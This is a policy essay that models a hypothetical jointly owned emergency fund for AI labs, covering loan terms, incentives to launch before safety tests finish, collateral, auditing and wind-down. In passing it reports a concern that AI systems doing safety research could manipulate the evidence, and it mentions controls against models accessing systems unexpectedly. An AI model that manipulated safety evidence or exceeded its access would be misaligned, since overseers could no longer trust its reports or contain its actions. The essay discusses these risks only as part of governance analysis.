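Close financial monitoring would not necessarily make a lab's models safer either. A guarantor cares about harm to the public mainly when the resulting claims might leave the lab unable to pay its rent. A risky model that attracts many customers could make the guarantee look safer for years. Before signing, Nvidia could require a lab to keep a cash reserve, limit its new leases or test its models more thoroughly, as the New York Clearing House insisted on inspecting its members' books. But each condition would probably reduce Nvidia's sales.

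## A shared emergency fund for AI labs, worked through

A fund the labs owned jointly would have no chips to sell them, so it could attach safety conditions to its help more easily than a chipmaker could. No published proposal seems to describe a joint fund that lends to labs short of cash, but a few describe something similar.

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for failed banks and AI companies from the think tank New Consensus, would make large AI companies pay risk-based premiums into a "Digital Stability Fund". The money would pay for taking over failed companies rather than keeping them going. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the firms jointly liable for catastrophic damage to give them a reason to monitor one another. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) modeled an AI guarantee fund on the guarantees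 that protect the financial system, and also drew on a proposed compensation fund for victims of self-driving cars. None of these would lend to a lab in difficulty, so the fund in the following example is invented.

### The terms of the fund

The fund has five members. Each resembles the hypothetical lab that earns $3 billion a month, spends $5 billion and relies on investors for the other $2 billion.

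| Term | The invented fund |
| --- | --- |
| Members | Every company that trains models above a set amount of computing power, five at first |
| Contributions | $8 billion each, paid over four years, making $40 billion |
| Trigger | A member has less than three months' cash, cannot raise more on reasonable terms, and has finished agreed safety tests on its newest model |
| Largest loan | $6 billion, or three months of a member's shortfall |
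| Collateral | Chips, data centres and customers' contracts, but not model weights |
| Interest | Three percentage points above what the lab normally pays, rising by one point a month |
| Losses | The fund's reserves pay first, then the other members, up to another $8 billion each |
| Decisions | Independent directors, with no votes for employees of the labs |

Membership is compulsory because the strongest companies would otherwise stay out, as the better-capitalised banks did in Kansas. Google and Meta can pay for their AI work from their other businesses, so they have little need for the fund.

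Members pay in advance because they could easily ignore a bill that may never come. As Trout points out, American reactor owners began to police themselves effectively only after Three Mile Island, when they also started paying premiums upfront. The accident itself may explain most of that change, so the example only modestly supports upfront payment.

The directors are independent because a rival could gain from refusing a loan, or from reading the borrower's plans.

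### Why a lab might launch early

The fund is meant to remove one reason for carelessness, the fear of running out of money before a model is ready. Suppose survival is worth 100 to a lab's owners. If the lab finishes its safety tests before launching a new model, there is a 60 per cent chance that its cash will last until the launch. If it launches early, that chance rises to 90 per cent, but there is a 2 per cent chance of an accident that ruins the company. Finishing the tests is worth 60 and launching early is worth 88.2 (0.90 × 0.98 × 100), so the lab launches early.

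A loan available only to labs that finish their tests raises the value of waiting to 95, so the lab waits. If any lab short of cash can borrow, launching early no longer risks running out of money. Launching early is then worth 98, so the lab does that again.

| What the fund does | Finish the tests | Launch early | The lab's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60 | 88.2 | Launch early |
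| Lends only to labs that finish the tests | 95 | 88.2 | Finish the tests |
| Lends to any lab short of cash | 95 | 98 | Launch early |
| Lends to any lab and also rescues labs after accidents | 95 | 100 | Launch early |

These results depend on the numbers assumed. If the chance of a ruinous accident is 10 per cent, an early launch is worth 81 with no fund and 90 if any lab can get a loan. The lab would launch early without a fund but finish its tests with one, even though the loan has no safety condition. The same is true whenever the chance of ruin is between 5 and 33 per cent. The loan removes the shortage of cash, but the owners still fear an accident, much as limited rescues make banks more careful in Cordella and Levy Yeyati's model. That benefit disappears if the fund also rescues labs after accidents.

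A safety condition can also fail. If launching first wins customers who stay, survival might be worth 108 to the early lab instead of 100. Launching early would then be worth 95.3, slightly more than waiting with a loan. A loan doesn't keep a lab from falling behind its rivals. Trout thinks the pressure to launch early is strong, because many start-ups see falling behind as a more immediate threat to survival than a rare accident.

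The lab's managers must also trust the fund. If they think there is a probability *p* that it will lend when they need it, finishing the tests is worth 60 + 35*p*. That exceeds 88.2 only if *p* is above about 81 per cent.

These sums leave out harm to the public. If the accident would cost the public 1,000, a 2 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 20. When any lab can get a loan, the owners gain 3 by launching early while the public loses 20. If the accident would cost the public 10,000, the expected loss rises to 200 and the owners still gain 3. Lawsuits would not change this, because the example already assumes that an accident costs the owners the whole company. The fund can make the safer choice affordable, but only insurance premiums, fees or regulation can make a lab take account of harm to the public.

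### What to charge for a loan

A high rate can keep away labs that could still raise money elsewhere, as Bagehot intended, but it would not deter a reckless lab that was desperate for cash. If the lab in the example is worth $100 billion, its owners would gladly pay 50 per cent interest, or $3 billion for a year, on a $6 billion loan that saved it. The invented fund's rate is probably high enough to deter labs with other sources of money, and the monthly increase, modelled on the tax on Aldrich-Vreeland notes, encourages prompt repayment.

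A fund could charge much more by taking shares in the borrower, as the government did with AIG. But a high price can make the safety condition ineffective. The loan saves the lab in 35 of every 100 cases. If the owners have to give up a fifth of the company each time, finishing the tests is worth 88 (60 + 35 × 0.8), slightly less than launching early without a loan. If they lost 79.9 per cent, as on AIG's terms, finishing the tests would be worth only 67. Terms that look suitably tough after a crisis would lead this lab to launch early to avoid needing the fund.

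The fund should instead save its harshest terms for borrowers that break their promises. If a lab that has borrowed must hand over 5 per cent of its shares for launching before it finishes its tests, the early launch is worth 93.1 instead of 98, and the lab does better to wait. A small penalty is enough because it applies only to early launches, whereas a high interest rate also reduces the value of waiting.

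### Can anyone tell whether a lab is solvent?

A bank examiner can estimate how many borrowers will repay by looking at how similar borrowers have behaved. But much of a lab's value lies in profits from models it has not yet built. Suppose a lab owes $50 billion and has chips and other property worth $10 billion. Its next models will be worth $400 billion if they succeed and nothing if they fail. The lab is solvent only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 15 per cent will value the lab's assets at $20 billion more than its debts, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent will value them at $20 billion less. A crash in AI shares would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of this chance.

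New Consensus avoids such guesses by counting only physical assets, at today's sale price, and patents and software that have already earned money. It subtracts debts and gives no value to brand or hoped-for profits. The formula sets what the government should pay for a failed company, and it works well for that because it keeps taxpayers from paying bubble prices. It would be a poor test for emergency loans, since most labs that depend on investors would fail it even in good times. A test that accepted investors' valuations from before the crash would pass nearly every lab.

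The fund's directors could more usefully ask what a lab could repay if it stopped developing new models. Suppose the lab spends $5 billion a month, of which $2.5 billion goes on running its existing models. Without new development, its monthly income of $3 billion would leave $0.5 billion for repayments. At 8 per cent interest, it could repay a $6 billion loan in just over a year, but a $24 billion loan would take almost five. Customers would probably have moved to newer models long before then. The invented fund therefore lends at most $6 billion, which might be enough to finish a round of safety tests but not to pay for a new generation of models.

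### Chips and weights as collateral

Lending against an asset's normal price works for a sound bond, but chips lose value as they age. Suppose a lab's chips cost $10 billion and would sell a year later for $7 billion in normal times, or $3 billion in a crash. A lender that advanced 75 per cent of the normal price, as New York's clearing house might have done, would lend $5.25 billion. If the chips' normal price falls to $5 billion by the time the loan is due, they no longer cover the loan, even though the panic is over. The fund should therefore lend against the price it expects at the end of the loan, which here would limit it to 75 per cent of $5 billion, or $3.75 billion.

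New Consensus warns that in a crash, lenders selling seized chips would push prices down further and weaken the collateral behind other loans. AI start-ups received nearly a quarter of all venture debt (loans to young, investor-backed companies) in 2024, and they often pledged their chips as security. The shared fund would be especially exposed because all five members would pledge similar chips. It would often do better to rent out a failed lab's chips than to sell them. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) suggests turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would also keep their chips off the market.

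Model weights are worse collateral than chips. A failed lab's rivals are the most likely buyers of its weights, and they also own the fund, so they might gain more from the borrower's default than from its repayment. If the fund lends nothing against the weights, it has no claim to them.

The fund would still need a say over where a lab's model weights went, since a desperate lab might sell them to anyone. A legal right to block a sale would achieve most of what the fund needs. The fund should not hold its own copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most powerful systems protect their models against well-resourced thieves and even their own senior staff, and a second copy would give both another target.

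### Why the fund is not elastic

The Federal Reserve can create the money it lends, but the labs' fund can lend only what its members have paid in or what it can borrow. The table shows how long $40 billion would cover the shortfalls of members in trouble if there were no limit on each loan.

| Labs cut off by investors | Combined monthly shortfall | How long the fund lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $2 billion | 20 months |
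| Two | $4 billion | 10 months |
| Five | $10 billion | 4 months |

If all five labs are in trouble at once, the fund can cover their shortfalls for four months, no longer than each lab could have covered its own by keeping its $8 billion contribution. Pooling helps only when members get into trouble at different times.

AI labs may well get into trouble at the same time because, as Ramzanali notes, the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of one another. The collapse of internet shares in 2000 shows how widely a loss of confidence can spread within one industry. Of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded around that time, about 4,800 had gone by the middle of 2003.

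The members' promise to pay another $8 billion each doesn't solve this. If one lab fails, the other four can supply up to $32 billion, but they can supply nothing if all five are short of cash.

The limit of $6 billion per loan does prevent a run on the fund, in which labs that feared a general crash would hurry to borrow before the money ran out. All five can borrow at once and leave $10 billion in the fund, but each then gets less than it paid in.

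A larger fund would help, but covering all five labs for a year without investors would take $120 billion. Trout describes a European rule that requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 per cent confidence. The fund could meet that standard with less than $120 billion if a year without investors came less than once in 200 years, but this would be hard to argue after the crashes of 2000 and 2008.

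During panics, New York's banks stretched their cash by accepting loan certificates from one another. Labs could not do the same, because they mostly owe money to chipmakers, landlords and staff rather than to other labs. But a member with its own data centres could lend computing power, which would cost it little if a slump had left some of its chips idle. The loan would cover only the borrower's computing bill, though that is probably the largest bill for many labs.

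Outside investors could add money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends for losses too extreme for ordinary insurance. But these bonds pay out only after a disaster, so they would not help a lab whose investors had lost interest.

Only a credit line from the government or the Federal Reserve could make the fund truly elastic. The public would then bear the losses in any crash that used up the industry's $40 billion, and lenders would have less reason to worry about a lab's risks. Without a credit line, managers might doubt that the fund would still have money in a general crash. If their confidence fell below the 81 per cent in the earlier example, they would go back to launching early.

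### Checking the safety tests

The fund can refuse loans to careless labs only if someone can check their tests. A checker would naturally start with each lab's safety framework, a published document that describes the dangers the lab looks for and how it will respond. But labs can revise these frameworks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have made parts of theirs depend on what rivals do.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from its more ambitious recommendations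 for the industry. It has made some commitments to follow those recommendations, but only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so too.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

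A loan that only required each lab to follow its own framework would therefore be weak. One careless launch by a company outside the fund could give OpenAI grounds to adjust its requirements. Anthropic might then lose confidence in its rivals, and its conditional commitments would lapse. Both labs could do less testing without breaking the terms of their loans. To prevent this, the loan agreement would have to name the tests and keep them unchanged until the lab repaid.

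In these clauses, both companies say in effect that their caution depends partly on their rivals' caution. The fund could give each lab better grounds for trusting the others by having its examiners check every member's tests in the same way. This would work only if all the important developers belonged, and Congress could not easily compel foreign ones to join.

Even fixed tests would leave the examiners with difficult judgements. Anthropic's recommendations call for a "strong argument" that a system is safe, rather than a pass mark, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may do much of the research behind these assessments and could manipulate the evidence. An examiner could confirm within days that a lab had run its tests, but would need much longer to decide whether the results showed the model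 to be safe. J. P. Morgan's examiner had the same difficulty at Knickerbocker in 1907, although he had only a trust company's accounts to assess.

Examination would therefore have to begin long before a lab asked for money. The White House's "Super Intelligence" accord might be a start. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026.

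The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that each company has agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor the safety of its models. The companies have also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

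Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges also remain voluntary, although the White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

An auditor who already knew a lab's systems could save the fund's examiners weeks of work in a crisis. But the auditor would need to report to the fund as well as to the lab, because a lab seeking an emergency loan has a strong reason to hide bad findings. The fund would also need tests for dangers other than unexpected access to computer systems, such as help with making biological weapons, which Anthropic's recommendations cover.

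### Punishing a borrower that breaks its promise

Checking a lab's conduct achieves little if the fund won't act on what it finds. Suppose the fund has paid out $4 billion of a $6 billion loan when the lab launches a model without finishing the tests the loan requires. If the fund stops lending, the lab fails and the fund recovers $1 billion from the collateral. If the fund pays the last $2 billion, it has a 90 per cent chance of getting all $6 billion back, which is worth $5.4 billion on average, or $3.4 billion after the extra payment. Enforcing the condition would therefore lose the fund's members $2.4 billion on average, so the directors would be tempted to find an excuse for the lab.

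Withholding the loan is a poor punishment because it hurts the lender. Transferring shares from the lab's owners to the fund hurts only the owners, so the directors could do it without putting the loan at risk. The lab would have to place the shares with a trustee before it received any money, since its owners would probably fight the transfer in court afterwards. The fund could also pay in small instalments, each after a completed test, so that it would never lose much by stopping.

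Members might also design easy tests, because every lab would like to qualify for a loan and each might accept a rival's easy test in return for the same favour. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes encouraged customers to tick boxes rather than reduce harm. The independent directors should therefore choose the tests, preferably with a government regulator's approval.

### Racing, new firms and antitrust law

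A lab with a fund behind it could keep less cash. A company that now seeks investors when it has fifteen months of money left might wait until it had six, and spend the difference on more chips. Banks made a similar adjustment after 1914. Labs would then need loans more often and race harder in the meantime.

The fund could counter this by requiring each member to hold enough cash to cover, say, six months of spending. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) similarly argues for adapting the buffers, stress tests and coordinated responses of post-2008 banking regulation to risks that build up at several AI developers at once. The fund's stress test might check whether every member could finish its current safety work if investors provided no money for six months.

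Rescuing labs also keeps more of them in the race. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that the more people can take a dangerous step on their own, the more likely one of them is to take it by mistake, even if they all mean well. If each of five labs independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a ruinous accident, the chance that at least one of them will is 9.6 per cent, compared with 7.8 per cent for four labs. Saving the fifth lab therefore adds 1.8 percentage points to the total risk, unless the conditions on its loan make it more careful. But letting it fail leaves customers with fewer companies to choose from and makes it harder to let any of the remaining labs fail.

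New companies might find it harder to compete. A contribution of $8 billion would keep out almost any start-up, and if lenders preferred companies with access to the fund, a newcomer outside it would also pay more to borrow. Basing contributions on spending would reduce the problem. Each of the five labs would still pay $8 billion, about 13 per cent of its yearly spending, while a new lab that spent $600 million a year would pay $80 million. Anthropic takes a similar view of safety rules in its policy, which it thinks should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But the fund would still have to test small labs if their models were dangerous.

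American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Labs that jointly finance a rival on condition that it delays a product until the product passes certain tests could be sued, even if their motive is safety. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a drug company's payment to a rival to delay a competing medicine can violate antitrust law. The labs could argue that their arrangement benefits the public, but they might not want to risk billions of dollars on whether a court would agree.

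Trout suggests that a government insurance requirement could protect cooperation on safety from antitrust claims. A law creating the fund could do the same, but the exemption would have to be narrow. The law might let members agree on tests but forbid them to discuss prices, customers or launch dates. The independent directors would see each lab's finances and plans, and would have to keep them from the other labs. That secrecy protects competition, but it also makes it harder for members to monitor one another, and such monitoring is one of the main reasons for having a shared fund.

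### An orderly wind-down

The alternative is to let a lab's owners lose everything while protecting its users and its models. New Consensus sets out how this might work.

1. A government council decides in advance which AI companies hospitals, banks and other important users could not easily replace. These companies prepare plans for keeping their services running.
2. When one of them fails, a public receiver takes control, removes its managers and keeps the service going. The receiver can forbid anyone to delete or transfer the model's weights.
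3. The government takes on the company's senior debt, meaning the debt with the first claim to repayment, and receives all of its shares. The old shareholders get nothing, and executives may have to return bonuses and other pay from the previous five years.
4. The lab becomes a non-profit research institute, on the model of the European physics laboratory CERN. Researchers can apply to use its models under safety rules.

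The main advantage over an emergency loan is that nobody has to decide in a few days whether the lab is solvent. Its owners lose their shares either way, so they cannot treat the scheme as insurance. But if the government takes on all of the senior debt, the banks and funds that hold it avoid any loss, as Continental Illinois's creditors did. The receiver could prevent this by paying senior lenders only what their collateral was worth.

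But an orderly wind-down does not stop a lab from launching early, because the owners' chance of survival is still 60 per cent if they finish the tests and 88.2 per cent if they do not. Punishing managers for failure can even strengthen their incentive to launch early. Suppose that losing their past pay makes failure cost them 20 instead of nothing. Finishing the tests is then worth 52 to them and launching early 85.8, so the advantage of launching early grows from 28.2 to 33.8. Like the owners of a nearly insolvent savings and loan association, the managers have a reason to gamble. It would be better to take back pay from managers who skipped tests than from every manager whose company failed.

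The plan for the weights also needs an exception for dangerous models. A receiver should be able to stop managers from destroying a valuable model or evidence of their own mistakes, but a lab might have good reason to delete a system it had found to be dangerous. The receiver would need safety experts who could tell the difference. Giving many outside researchers access to a powerful model would also create some of the security risks that Anthropic wants developers to guard against.

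A wind-down could cost much less than a rescue if the receiver stopped work on new models. The hypothetical lab earns $3 billion a month and spends $2.5 billion running its existing models, so it could serve its customers for a while without a subsidy. If a fifth of its customers left and costs stayed the same, it would lose $0.1 billion a month. New Consensus wants the institute to continue research, forbids mass layoffs and allows pay linked to private salaries. These terms would bring back much of the old $2 billion monthly shortfall. Staff could also resign even if the institute could not dismiss them.

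The hypothetical fund would lend up to $6 billion to a lab that had finished its tests. If the lab still could not find investors, a receiver would take over and wind it down, using the fund's remaining money to keep the service running while customers moved elsewhere. Congress would first have to create the receiver's powers, because the fund's loan agreement could not bind the lab's other creditors.
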